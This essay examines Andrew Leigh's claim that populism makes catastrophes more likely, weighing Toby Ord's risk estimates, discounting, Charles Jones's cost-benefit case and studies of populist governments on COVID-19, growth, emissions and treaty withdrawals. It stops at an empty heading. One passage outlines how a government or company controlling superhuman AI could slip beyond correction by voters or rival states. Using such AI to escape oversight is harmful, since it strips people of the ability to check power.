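# Andrew Leigh's argument that populism and extreme politics raise catastrophic risk

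## What does Leigh claim, and why does he think the stakes are so high?

Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and Labor member of parliament, argues in *What's the Worst That Could Happen? Existential Risk and Extreme Politics* (MIT Press, 2021) that populism makes the worst disasters more likely. The book covers pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI) not aligned with human goals. Leigh thinks any of these could end humanity or wreck its future, and that together they are more likely than most people suppose. According to a review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, he believes capable governments have to guard against such disasters because private citizens tend to underrate rare and distant ones. He argues that populists make this harder because they are hostile to expertise, institutions, international cooperation and consensus. He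 therefore treats populism as a risk factor, meaning something that makes other catastrophes more likely or harder to prevent, whether or not it is a catastrophe itself.

If the odds of disaster were tiny, a politics that doubled them would do little harm. So the odds come first.

### Leigh and his terms

Leigh took a doctorate in public policy at Harvard and was a professor of economics at the Australian National University before he entered parliament in 2010. By October 2026, when he gave the speech *What Should AI Love?* (2026) in Canberra, he was Assistant Minister for Productivity, Competition, Charities and Treasury. He had joined anti-nuclear rallies as a teenager, but in *What's the worst that could happen?*, an essay for the Lowy Institute, he recalls that his priority as a new member of parliament was "people's quality of life, not the end of life itself". He told the physicist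 Sean Carroll in a podcast interview in early 2022 that he was thinking about climate change in 2010 but not about runaway AI. Thinking in probabilities and an estimate by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord changed his priorities, and so did the COVID-19 pandemic. Global Geneva quotes his remark that, ironically, it took a pandemic to make him think about the long term.

Leigh uses "existential risk" to mean a danger that would end humanity or "fundamentally alter the trajectory of the human project". He often calls the same dangers catastrophic risks, though that term usually also covers very large disasters that humanity would survive. He told Carroll that a solar flare that knocked out the world's electricity would be bad but not catastrophic, because it is hard to see how it would wipe out humanity. He hesitated most over climate change, but included it because of work by the Harvard economist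 Martin Weitzman, who put the chance of 6°C of warming at perhaps one in ten and of 10°C at one in a hundred.

Leigh uses "populism" to mean politics that pits a pure mass of people against a vile elite, and it can come from the left or the right. He classifies politicians as egalitarian or libertarian, and as internationalist or populist. Barack Obama and Joe Biden are internationalist egalitarians, while Mitt Romney is an internationalist libertarian. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are populist egalitarians, and Donald Trump and Sarah Palin are populist libertarians. Leigh cares most about the divide between internationalists and populists, which puts Sanders and Trump on the same side even though they agree on very little.

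Leigh's scheme defines populism as the opposite of internationalism, which makes hostility to international cooperation part of the word's meaning. It follows from this definition that populists are bad at such cooperation, so this is not a finding about them. The scheme also doesn't settle whether a populist like Sanders is as dangerous as a populist like Trump. Leigh says that most of the populist leaders now in office are right-wing.

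### One in six

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. He defines an existential catastrophe as anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, so a permanent dystopia would count even if billions of people were alive in it. The main parts of the estimate appear in his talk *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) and in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary by a researcher who writes as MichaelA.

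| Danger | Ord's odds over a century | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human making | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Other dangers of human making (dystopias, nanotechnology and so on) | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |

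Natural dangers such as asteroids add next to nothing. Leigh told Carroll that he would add widespread authoritarianism, with surveillance technology to sustain it.

Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister from 1988 to 1996, admired the book but complained in his review, *Meeting the challenge of Global Extinction* (2022), that neither Leigh nor Ord properly explains the method behind the separate figures. He called them "knowledgeable guesstimates", and he could not see how they combine to give one in six.

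The seven rows add up to about 19%. If the dangers are independent and humanity has to survive each one, the combined risk is about 18%. Both figures are close to one in six, or 16.7%, given that Ord rounded his estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten. Evans attributed the whole one in six to AI, engineered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, but those four add up to only 13.5%, or about one in seven. More than a quarter of the total comes from the two rows for unforeseen and miscellaneous dangers.

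The method is harder to defend, because the figures are judgements rather than measurements. Ord warns readers not to treat them as objective, and says that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from one in thirty to three in ten. The statistician Steven Stern discussed the problem after Leigh used the figure in a Melbourne speech. In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), he separates calibration, whether the numbers are right, from discrimination, whether they rank the dangers in the right order. Stern sees no basis for thinking Ord's values are well calibrated, because nobody can check a forecast of extinction the way a weather forecaster who often says "one in six" can check how often it rained. Estimates differ even where a record exists. Ord puts the chance of extinction by asteroid at one in a million, while a calculation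 that Stern cites, based on the history of impacts on the moon, puts it at one in 300 million.

When Carroll pressed him, Leigh called the numbers "heavily back of the envelope" and said he wanted only a rough order of magnitude. The point, he said, is that "it's bigger than you'd think". That is a reasonable reply to Stern, but less so to the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which argues that forecasts of extinction by AI are too shaky for governments to use at all. AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total. Without it, about 9% remains, which is still alarming, but most of that comes from engineered pandemics and unspecified dangers.

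In February 2024 Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new numbers because none had changed much. The climate revision affects Leigh's reason for including climate change, which was the small chance of extreme warming. According to Ord, the UN's climate panel now thinks it 95% likely that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by less than 5°C.

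Leigh often compares the one in six risk to playing Russian roulette once a century. The chance of surviving ten rounds is (5/6)^10, or about 16%, which is why he writes in his Lowy Institute essay that humanity has a five in six chance of never reaching the year 3000. This calculation assumes that every century will be as dangerous as this one. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the future he describes in the same essay, in which the Earth has a billion years before the sun engulfs it and 30 million generations are still to come. At a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity can expect to last about six centuries, and those generations will never arrive, however well this century goes. The two claims are consistent only if the danger is high now and falls steeply later.

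### Do future lives count for less?

Leigh's argument depends on giving weight to those generations' lives. Economists usually shrink future benefits and harms by a yearly percentage called a discount rate. At 5% a year, anything 500 years away shrinks by a factor of 1.05^500, or about 39 billion, so one life now counts for nearly five times as much as 8 billion lives 500 years from now. By the same arithmetic, Christopher Columbus's life is worth more than the lives of everyone alive today. Leigh finds both results absurd and refuses to discount lives at all. He told Carroll that the philosopher Will MacAskill calls the preference for people alive now "presentism" and compares it to racism and sexism.

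The Columbus example is a good argument against a 5% discount rate, but a weaker argument for a rate of zero. At 1% a year, one life today counts for about 145 lives 500 years from now, which many people would also reject, but less quickly. Leigh's case for zero depends on a principle he takes from MacAskill, that a person's date of birth has no bearing on their worth.

Carroll worried instead that nobody knows what will help people centuries from now, and that a later generation may cheaply fix what looks expensive today. Leigh accepted this as a reason to choose different actions, but not as a reason to value future people less. He is right that these are separate questions, although in a budget either would be a reason to spend less now.

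### The house and the mobile phone

Leigh's favourite comparison is with household insurance. Households insure against fire, even though a fire is unlikely, because the premium is a small share of their income and the loss would ruin them, but they do not insure a mobile phone against loss. In an interview reported by Global Geneva, Leigh complained that politics focuses on problems as minor as a lost phone.

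The fire insurance argument doesn't depend on a precise probability or on trillions of future people. But the comparison is a little too reassuring, because fire insurance pays for rebuilding and nobody could collect after an extinction. Leigh wants governments to buy something closer to a smoke alarm, which is worth the money only if it works.

One reviewer criticized the book for comparing risks over a century with the reader's risk of dying from an everyday danger in the next year. A comparison with the reader's lifetime risk would have been fairer. The difference in timescale matters because the risks change over time. A one-in-ten risk from AI this century does not imply a one-in-a-thousand risk next year; the reviewer thought the yearly risk was far lower than that at the time and likely to rise.

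Leigh made the same mistake with Carroll, when he likened one in six to a 90-year-old's chance of dying within a year. The best-known comparison avoids it. Penguin's *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* page, which advertises the book, describes death in a catastrophe as fifteen times more likely than death in a car crash, and the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *What's the worst that could happen?* page repeats the ratio for Australians. Dividing one in six by fifteen gives a one in ninety chance of dying in a car crash, which makes sense only as a lifetime risk. The comparison's fault is instead that it counts every existential catastrophe as a death, although Ord's figure includes some that people would survive.

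Leigh's comparison with house fires still supports his point when both risks are measured per year. A one-in-six risk spread evenly over a century is about one in 550 a year, while Leigh puts the yearly chance of a house fire at one in 300. The fire is more likely, and people routinely insure against it.

### The economics of extinction

Leigh returned to the subject in his Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He kept Ord's estimate of the total risk, now given as 17%, with about 10 points from AI and 3 from engineered pandemics, which together make up three quarters of it. In support, he added a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median estimate among respondents for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was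 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

The lecture applies Ord's one-in-six figure to extinction, which it defines as "No survivors, no recovery, no second act". Ord's figure also covers unrecoverable collapse and dystopia, so it overstates the chance of extinction alone.

Leigh's economic case starts from a standard formula for welfare over time:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt, from now to infinity

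Here u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from what they consume at time t, ρ is the discount rate and E marks an expected value. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recession or a war lowers c_t for a while. Extinction sets S_t to zero permanently, so all later wellbeing drops out of the sum. But the sum still discounts the future at rate ρ, and at 5% the distant future counts for almost nothing even if humanity survives.

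Leigh responds to this with an argument that doesn't depend on valuing future generations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from what people already pay to avoid small risks of death. On the usual valuation, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger would come within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending reduces the risk. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% is justified even if people not yet born are given no value. Leigh reports a figure above 8% for Jones's baseline case and repeats his comparison with COVID-19, when countries gave up around 4% of GDP to limit deaths.

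Jones prices small reductions in risk to people now alive, which is a better foundation than the Columbus example. Someone who discounts the future heavily, or who thinks that people who never exist cannot lose anything, can still accept it. Jones's price is also finite, which answers the columnist Crispin Hull's objection in *Weakness of economics of extinction* (July 2026) that an infinite loss implies an infinite price, which no government will pay. His calculation still requires a probability of disaster, with all the weaknesses of Ord's, and some evidence that money would reduce that probability.

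Leigh gives five reasons why governments invest so little in preventing catastrophes, even though he considers prevention good value. Future people cannot vote or pay. Survival is a global public good, so each country hopes that others will pay for it. Firms and states earn more from dangerous capabilities than from safeguards. The probabilities are uncertain because there is no long record like the one for house fires. And politicians get news coverage for responding to a crisis but have nothing to show for preventing one. Populism is not one of the five reasons, and every elected government faces these incentives, including those that Leigh would call internationalist. He therefore also has to show that populists do worse than their rivals under the same pressures.

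## How is populism supposed to make catastrophes more likely?

Leigh argues that long-term threats call for strong science, effective institutions, global engagement, and a sense of cooperation and order. In a line that Evans quotes from the book, Leigh calls populists "anti-intellectual, anti-institutional, anti-international and anti-irenic" ("irenic" means seeking peace and consensus). Each trait undermines one of the four requirements, so Leigh doesn't expect populists to lead well in a crisis. He adds a second route to disaster, in which populists win an election and then dismantle democracy.

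In a Halloween speech that the Australian Treasury published, Leigh said that populists have the four traits "by definition". By that definition, a politician who attacks judges but trusts epidemiologists would only partly qualify as a populist. Evidence can still show whether the leaders Leigh calls populists did the damage he describes, and whether that damage made a catastrophe more likely.

### Four requirements and four traits

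A government won't prepare for a danger it doesn't believe in, and for most of these dangers it has to take the word of scientists. Right-wing populists often count scientists among the elite. In *How Populism Imperils the Planet*, Leigh (2021) cites Donald Trump, who called climate change a hoax, and the Dutch politician Thierry Baudet, who complains of "climate change hysteria". In Hungary, allies of Viktor Orbán put scientists on a list of "mercenaries" working for the philanthropist George Soros. Leigh concludes that not every populist denies climate change but "virtually all climate deniers are populists".

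Leigh's own figures support a weaker claim. Right-wing populists held 15% of the seats in the European Parliament and cast about half of the votes against climate and energy resolutions, so they were between five and six times as likely to vote no as other members. But the other half of the no votes came from members outside this group, some of whom presumably accepted the science and disliked the policy.

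Agencies have to turn warnings into policy, and the news media have to report them accurately. Christopher Coyne, who reviewed Leigh's book for the Independent Institute, explains that populists' hostility to both makes good policy harder to design and accurate information harder to spread. Leigh's clearest case of weakened controls is Brazil, where President Jair Bolsonaro relaxed the rules on clearing land in the Amazon. By mid-2019 fires had burned an area the size of Yellowstone National Park, and Leigh feared that continued clearing would push the forest towards a tipping point. Later events fit his account. Brazil's satellite monitoring showed clearing rising from about 7,500 square kilometres in the year before Bolsonaro's election to 13,000 in 2021, then falling to about 6,300 in 2024 under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who beat him in 2022.

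Institutions can also be weak for reasons other than populism, though. Leigh told Carroll that the Biological Weapons Convention has a smaller monitoring budget than a typical McDonald's restaurant. Its member states, which have governments of every kind, set that budget. ProMED, a non-profit disease-reporting network that picked up COVID-19 early, ran on about $1 million a year. Coyne makes the more basic objection that governments created the threat of nuclear war. Building the bomb took strong science and effective institutions. The qualities Leigh requires therefore make the world safer only when governments use them for prevention.

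The third requirement, global engagement, matters because no country can stop a pandemic or a warming climate alone. Leigh compares a country that refuses to cut its emissions to someone who drops litter because one more piece will hardly show. He says populists see dealings with foreigners as a contest that one side can win only if the other loses. In an October speech published by the Australian Treasury (2025), he explained that people who think the number of jobs is fixed will see every migrant as a threat. In the Institute of Community Directors Australia's *The politics of abundance and the perils of 'zero-sum' thinking*, Leigh argues that negotiators who think this way miss bargains that would benefit both sides. Coyne notes that the same attitude can also raise tensions between countries, which directly increases the danger from nuclear weapons.

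Leigh argues that populism inflames domestic politics, which makes it harder for rival parties to cooperate. He points out that American politicians of both parties have funded asteroid tracking but are bitterly divided over climate change. The parties could still cooperate on climate in 2006, when California's Democratic legislature passed a cap on emissions and the Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, signed it. Leigh reports that two fifths of voters in each party now think their opponents are evil. Populists benefit from this hostility, but it is hard to tell how much of it they caused, because the figure is the same for both parties.

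All four traits encourage short-termism, because populists win support by serving their followers' immediate grievances. The political scientist Paul 't Hart (2021), in *Welcome to the Titanic*, a review of Leigh's book, points out that these traits are central to populists' appeal, and that populists overlook slow-moving dangers as a by-product. On this view, a populist who took up pandemic preparedness would give up the method that won the election. Other politicians also neglect distant dangers, for the reasons Leigh gives in his Giblin Lecture, but they can change course with less harm to themselves.

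### COVID-19 and the Australian fringe

In his Lowy Institute essay, Leigh writes that populists' anger and their contempt for experts and institutions made the pandemic "much worse". He told The Canberra Times that in Australia, Craig Kelly, an MP who had left the governing Liberals for the United Australia Party, was spreading misinformation about COVID-19, and that One Nation, a right-wing populist party, was undermining health policy.

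Neither party was in government, and about 95% of Australians over 16 had received two doses of vaccine by March 2022. Kelly lost his seat two months later. Leigh told Carroll that the national vaccination rate was good and that the failure was among Indigenous Australians. Before the government reached many of their communities, they had heard a rumour that they were getting the vaccine first as test subjects. This is a serious example of misinformation costing lives, but Leigh did not trace the rumour to either party.

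Trump's record on vaccines is more mixed than the four traits would predict. His administration paid for Operation Warp Speed, which helped produce COVID-19 vaccines in under a year and is hard to describe as anti-intellectual. His second-term record is much closer to Leigh's description. In August 2025 his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, which researchers can adapt quickly to a new virus. Trump also took the United States out of the World Health Organization in January 2026.

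One Nation has become more important since Leigh mentioned it. In a February 2026 speech published by the Australian Department of Home Affairs (2026), a Labor minister quoted a newspaper column suggesting that the party's leader, Pauline Hanson, could dominate a new right-wing coalition. The minister was attacking political opponents, so the warning deserves some skepticism. But Hull wrote in July 2026 that One Nation wanted to abandon the target of net zero emissions and that the Coalition, the main conservative opposition, had followed it. If Hull is right that One Nation influenced the Coalition, this is a better Australian example than the pandemic, because it shows how a populist party can change policy without winning office.

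### Paris and Tehran

Leigh writes that Trump's withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal "made these two catastrophic risks worse". The withdrawals alone don't show that the risk of a catastrophe rose, and the evidence that it did is better for Iran than for Paris.

The first withdrawal from Paris took effect in November 2020 and lasted until February 2021, when the United States rejoined under Joe Biden. No other country followed the United States out. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. In January 2026 he also ordered the country out of the United Nations climate convention on which the Paris agreement rests. These withdrawals will probably do more harm than the three-month absence, but they are too recent to have had a visible effect on the climate. The world was already off course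 before Trump returned. Leigh told Carroll in early 2022 that only a handful of countries had policies consistent with 2°C of warming, and that the United States and Australia were not among them. Ord thought in 2024 that the existential risk from climate change had fallen since 2020, so the first withdrawal did not prevent an improvement.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%. Trump left the deal in May 2018. International inspectors found that Iran stayed within the main limits until mid-2019, when it began to exceed them openly and said it was responding to the American withdrawal. By April 2021 it was enriching to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons normally use. The sequence and Iran's stated reason are good evidence that the withdrawal weakened the limits.

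They are much weaker evidence about what came later. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a larger war followed in February 2026. Seven years passed between the withdrawal and the first bombs, during which Biden tried and failed to revive the deal and Israel fought Iran's allies. Someone who blames the withdrawal for the war has to show that the deal would have survived all this. A war over Iran also would not necessarily end humanity. Leigh reasonably argues that each additional nuclear power makes nuclear war more likely. But the arsenals that could cause a nuclear winter are mainly American and Russian, and Iran adds to that danger chiefly as another possible cause of conflict between the two countries.

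### An international panel on AI

Leigh's AI example is from 2018, when Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau and French president Emmanuel Macron proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Leigh told Carroll that the Trump administration didn't support the idea, partly because it thought the panel would slow the technology down. Leigh argued that safeguards should be in place before the technology is built.

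The proposal became the Global Partnership on AI, which began work in June 2020. It was a looser body than its founders had first proposed, with no power over anyone, but the United States did eventually join as a founding member while Trump, the populist in Leigh's example, was still president.

After a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, governments commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, and several set up institutes to test advanced models. In his Giblin Lecture, published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh lists the United States among the members of an international network of these institutes. The network's mission statement, which he cites, dates from November 2024, two months before Trump returned to office. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute, dropping the word "safety".

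The United Nations came closest to the original idea in August 2025, when its General Assembly created an independent 40-member scientific panel on AI. The following month an American official told the UN that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to bring AI under central control. In February 2026 the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's first members. The panel went ahead, but its reports will matter less if the United States, which has the leading AI companies, ignores them.

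American policy since 2025 fits well with Leigh's prediction that an agreement on AI safety will "likely prove impossible if the populists run the show". But governments he would not call populist have not produced such an agreement either. The Bletchley declaration, which China and Biden's government both signed, was voluntary. Biden's government also signed the Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI, which opened in 2024, but that treaty deals with human rights rather than runaway AI, and it doesn't require countries to apply it to national security. In February 2025, the United States and Britain's Labour government both refused to sign a summit declaration in Paris.

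Free-riding and rivalry between countries, two of the obstacles to an agreement in Leigh's lecture, would remain without populists. A populist government in Washington makes an agreement less likely, but saying it makes one impossible overstates its role.

### From the ballot box to dictatorship

The second way populism could make catastrophes more likely is by destroying democracy. In a passage that 't Hart quotes, Leigh warns of populists who "become authoritarian demagogues". His historical examples are Adolf Hitler, Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, all of whom first came to power through democratic processes. Marcos and Chávez won presidential elections, while Hitler led the largest party but never won a majority in a free election, and needed the German president to appoint him chancellor. Marcos imposed martial law in 1972, near the end of his last permitted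 term.

Leigh's recent cases are Hungary and Turkey, where the process was more gradual. Orbán used his parliamentary majority to fill the courts with loyalists and rewrite the constitutional and electoral rules, according to RealClearPolicy's *How a Democracy Dies* (2017). No tanks appeared in the streets, and people kept voting. Leigh describes in a list of recommended books how Chávez and Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan similarly wore down the checks on their power, often without openly breaking the law, while claiming to be the true voice of the people.

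Gradual change is difficult to recognize while it is happening, so several writers offer warning signs. Leigh's book has seven, which he calls "deadly sins". A shorter list comes from Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt's *How Democracies Die*, which is among the books he recommends. Koirala (2024), in *Unmasking Authoritarianism*, summarizes its four signs:

- weak commitment to the democratic rules
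- denial that opponents are legitimate, for example by calling them foreign agents
- tolerance or encouragement of violence
- readiness to restrict the liberties of opponents and the media

In *Autocratic Legalism*, the law professor Kim Lane Scheppele proposes a simpler test, in which suspicion should begin when an elected leader mounts a sustained attack on the institutions meant to check him.

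Wealth does not always protect a democracy from collapse. According to the Wilson Center's *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?*, populist mobilization brought down democracy in Turkey, Venezuela and Thailand, the wealthiest democracies ever to revert to autocracy. Coyne adds that a government might acquire excessive powers while fighting the dangers that worry Leigh. He cites the economic historian Robert Higgs, who documented how governments grow during emergencies and keep much of the new power afterwards.

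### Could a nationalist tyranny cover the world?

A dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe only if it covered the world and lasted more or less forever. One reviewer objected that populists are unlikely to produce such a regime, because they are inward-looking nationalists, and nationalists of different countries don't readily submit to a single ruler. The reviewer also thought Leigh had shifted the meaning of totalitarianism, because Ord is concerned with a permanent loss of humanity's potential and Leigh mostly with terrible national or regional regimes.

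Leigh's own cases support the objection. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime after twelve years, and a popular uprising removed Marcos in 1986. RealClearPolicy lists Poland among the countries where elected leaders subverted democratic institutions, but Polish voters voted out the ruling party in 2023.

Tyranny could also spread by imitation, without a world ruler. The political scientist Susan Stokes finds statistical evidence that attacks on democracy encourage further attacks, with later leaders copying early innovators such as Chávez and Orbán. Autocrats also help one another. Pearls and Irritations' *Demagogues, despots and the rise of 'phantom democracies'* illustrates this with the medal Vladimir Putin awarded India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, in 2024, although a medal is weak evidence of a common project.

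Imitation might produce a world of dictatorships, but keeping it that way is much harder. If 50 tyrannies covered the globe and each had a 1% chance of collapsing in any year, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 would survive a decade would be 0.99^500, or less than 1%. For a 90% chance that all of them survived a century, each regime's yearly risk of collapse would have to be about one in 47,000. Autocrats who prop each other up would do better than this, since their fates would no longer be independent, but their support for each other would have to reduce the risk enormously for all of them to last that long.

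Leigh thinks surveillance technology might make future dictatorships harder to overthrow. Past dictators could not watch everyone, so conspirators could meet in private. *The Age of the Strongman* likewise warns that new technology lets strongmen monitor their citizens' movements and behaviour. A regime that detects every plot early could survive much longer than Marcos did. Surveillance would help less against a foreign army or a quarrel over the succession, so it answers the objection about permanence better than the objection about worldwide reach.

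Leigh gives a stronger answer on reach in his 2026 lecture, although he doesn't present it as a reply to the reviewer. He argues that a government or company that controlled AI far beyond human ability might gain so large an advantage that rival states could no longer balance its power and voters could no longer correct it. An inward-looking nationalist could then dominate the world without persuading other nationalists, but so could a technocrat or a chief executive. Populism adds to this danger mainly if it has already removed the courts, legislators and officials that might have restrained whoever first controls such AI.

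## Does the evidence show that populists manage grave risks worse?

Leigh picked his own examples, so they can't show whether populists do worse than other leaders who face the same problems. Several groups of researchers have made that comparison. The main databases they use classify leaders by their rhetoric, not by how they governed, so researchers can use them to test what Leigh's definition assumes.

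### How many populists hold office?

In his Lowy Institute essay, Leigh writes that the number of populist leaders in office has "quintupled" since 1990. He doesn't name a source there, but the figure matches the Tony Blair Institute's count in *Populists in Power Around the World* (2018) of four populist leaders or parties in power in 1990 and 20 in 2018.

The institute explained its rules in an update, *High Tide* (2020). To be included, a leader or party has to score highly on at least two of three traits: anti-elite rhetoric, attempts to delegitimize opponents, and a claim to be the only voice of the people. They must also have first won national office as populists, in a country that was a democracy at the time. These rules exclude Vladimir Putin, who took up populism after Russian democracy had eroded, but include Alexander Lukashenko, who has ruled Belarus since 1994. They also include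 Junichiro Koizumi, Japan's prime minister from 2001 to 2006, though few people would call him a danger to humanity.

"Quintupled" was right for 2018 but is now out of date. The Tony Blair Institute's *Divisiveness or Delivery* (2024) put the number of populist leaders in office at 19 in 2019 and 11 at the start of 2023. The institute's latest count, 12 at the start of 2024, is three times the 1990 figure. The Harvard International Review's *A Toxic Brand* lists victories for Trump and India's Narendra Modi in 2024 and for establishment politicians in Canada and Romania in 2025. Only Trump's victory changes the total, since Modi was already in office and neither Canada nor Romania had a populist leader to replace.

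The number of populist leaders matters less for Leigh's argument than which countries they govern. The four populists of 1990 led Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Poland, none of which had nuclear weapons. The institute's list for 2019 includes the leaders of the United States, India and Israel, all of which have them. Populists could therefore have become more dangerous even as their number fell.

### Deaths from COVID-19

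The pandemic is the closest thing to a common test of governments, because it reached nearly all of them within a few months. Bayerlein, Boese and colleagues (2021) compared 42 countries using weekly data from 2020. All belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, or to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The researchers classed 11 governments as populist, including those of Brazil, India, Hungary and the United Kingdom.

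According to the Kiel Institute, a German economic research institute, excess mortality averaged about 8% in countries without a populist government and almost 18% in countries with one. Excess mortality measures deaths above what would have been expected without the pandemic. Controlling for other differences between countries left a gap of about 8 percentage points. Populist governments took weaker measures, and people in their countries moved around more as the year went on.

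That is a large effect, but it is based on only 11 governments. Four of them were in Poland, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Hungary, close neighbours that suffered the same wave of infections in autumn 2020. With so few governments, it also matters which ones are labelled populist, and the Blair Institute's 2020 list does not include Britain's.

*Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality*, which used earlier data and a statistical procedure to select control variables, found no association between populist government and deaths. Government effectiveness and people's trust in government and in one another did predict deaths. The researchers warned that the patterns might change as the pandemic developed, so the study of all of 2020 deserves more weight. But the result on trust suggests another explanation for the gap. People who distrust institutions may be more likely both to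 elect a populist and to ignore health advice.

### Economies and institutions

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023), in *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, studied a much longer period. They searched 770 books, chapters and articles to classify almost 1,500 leaders of 60 countries since 1900, and identified 51 as populists. Their classifications agree with the Blair Institute's in 91% of cases.

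To estimate what would have happened without the populist, the researchers built a "synthetic" double of each country, a weighted mix of countries that had no populist leaders and whose combined economy had followed the same path over the previous 15 years. The real country began to fall behind its double two or three years after the populist took office, and after 15 years its GDP per head was about 10% lower. The researchers then tested the method on false cases. When they pretended that each populist had arrived five years early, no gap opened until the true date. When they assigned populists to countries that had none, the gap was only a quarter to a third as large.

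Institutions declined too. After ten years, countries under populists scored 5 to 15 points below their doubles on indexes of judicial independence, fair elections and press freedom. The authors compare this gap to the one between Norway and Colombia.

These checks make a causal reading plausible, but the authors admit that no perfect method exists. Populists often take over after a crisis, and they estimate that a banking crisis raises the chance of a populist government by more than 40 percentage points. The doubles had been through about as many banking crises as the real countries, which supports a causal reading, but some older weakness could still have caused both the populist's victory and the decline.

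Chuang, Holian and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "Populist Leaders and the Economy"*, reran the original paper's simpler regressions, in which growth was about one percentage point a year lower in the five years after a populist took office. Small changes in how they coded the leaders made little difference. But when they added the years 1915 to 1945, the estimated shortfall fell to 0.43 points and was no longer statistically significant. They did not test the synthetic doubles.

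The findings on institutions matter more for Leigh's argument than the economic ones, because a country that is 10% poorer has not suffered a catastrophe. Leigh warns that elected populists can become dictators, and eight of the 51 populists in the data, or about one in six, became fully authoritarian. Most of those cases are historical. Without the same figure for other leaders, it is unclear how much populism adds to the risk. The Tony Blair Institute suggests one reason why most populists do not become fully authoritarian. In Poland, attacks on the courts and the media energized the opposition but left elections competitive enough for it to win, whereas Turkey's government did much more to restrict its rivals.

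### Emissions

Recent studies of climate change have conflicting results. Balado-Naves, Llorca and Jamasb (2026), in *Does Populism Hinder the Green Transition*, followed 230 EU regions from 1995 to 2022 and compared changes in emissions where populist prime ministers took office with changes elsewhere. In their baseline estimates, emissions were 2.2% to 4.3% higher under populists. Emissions trends in the two groups had not diverged beforehand, which supports the view that populists caused the difference. Right-wing prime ministers accounted for the entire effect.

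The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Allowing the effect to vary between cases produced a far larger estimate, around 9% for each additional year of populist rule. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because all the regions of a country get the same prime minister on the same day. *Exploring the linkages between populist leadership and greenhouse gas emissions* reports results in the same direction. Across 64 countries from 2000 to 2018, populist leadership was associated with higher emissions, more corruption and fewer environmental policies.

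Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025) studied a related question in *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy*. Using data on 160 countries between 1991 and 2022, they looked at what happened after a country's score on a standard index of democracy fell by at least a tenth of the scale. They found no significant effect on the number of climate policies or on emissions per head, even when they looked only at right-wing governments.

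Democratic decline is not the same as populism, and a count of new policies misses the repeal or weakening of old ones. The authors also warn that their data end in 2022 and that American reversals could still spread. Even so, the result fits poorly with Leigh's second route to disaster, through the loss of democracy, and with the view of Balado-Naves and colleagues that populists raise emissions partly by damaging institutions.

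### Leaving international bodies

Leigh's claim that populists abandon international cooperation has less support. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (2026), the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. They found no systematic link between withdrawal and either populism or nationalism. Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, or when their power was declining. About half of the departing countries later returned.

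The count covers only formal organizations with a secretariat and regular meetings, so it would not include agreements like the Iran nuclear deal. It also ends before January 2026, when Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. The authors call the length of that list unprecedented but note that it includes only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organizations the country belongs to.

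A government can also weaken an organization from inside. *Beyond Exit*, a comparison of Orbán's Hungary with the first Trump administration, distinguishes criticism, obstruction and extortion from withdrawal, and describes how both governments switched between tactics as it suited them. Hungary repeatedly held up EU aid to Ukraine while remaining a member, which a count of withdrawals would miss.

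Some populist governments, however, are quite willing to compromise internationally, as Meibauer (2025) notes in *Neoclassical realist theory of populist foreign policy*. Populists also work with one another. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), drawing on seven case studies, describes right-wing populists who build networks abroad and sometimes try to help their allies win power. Leigh can fairly reply that an alliance of populists is not much use for controlling a pandemic. But being hostile to existing international bodies does not make populists unable to cooperate.

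### The vaccine programme and the Sanders bill

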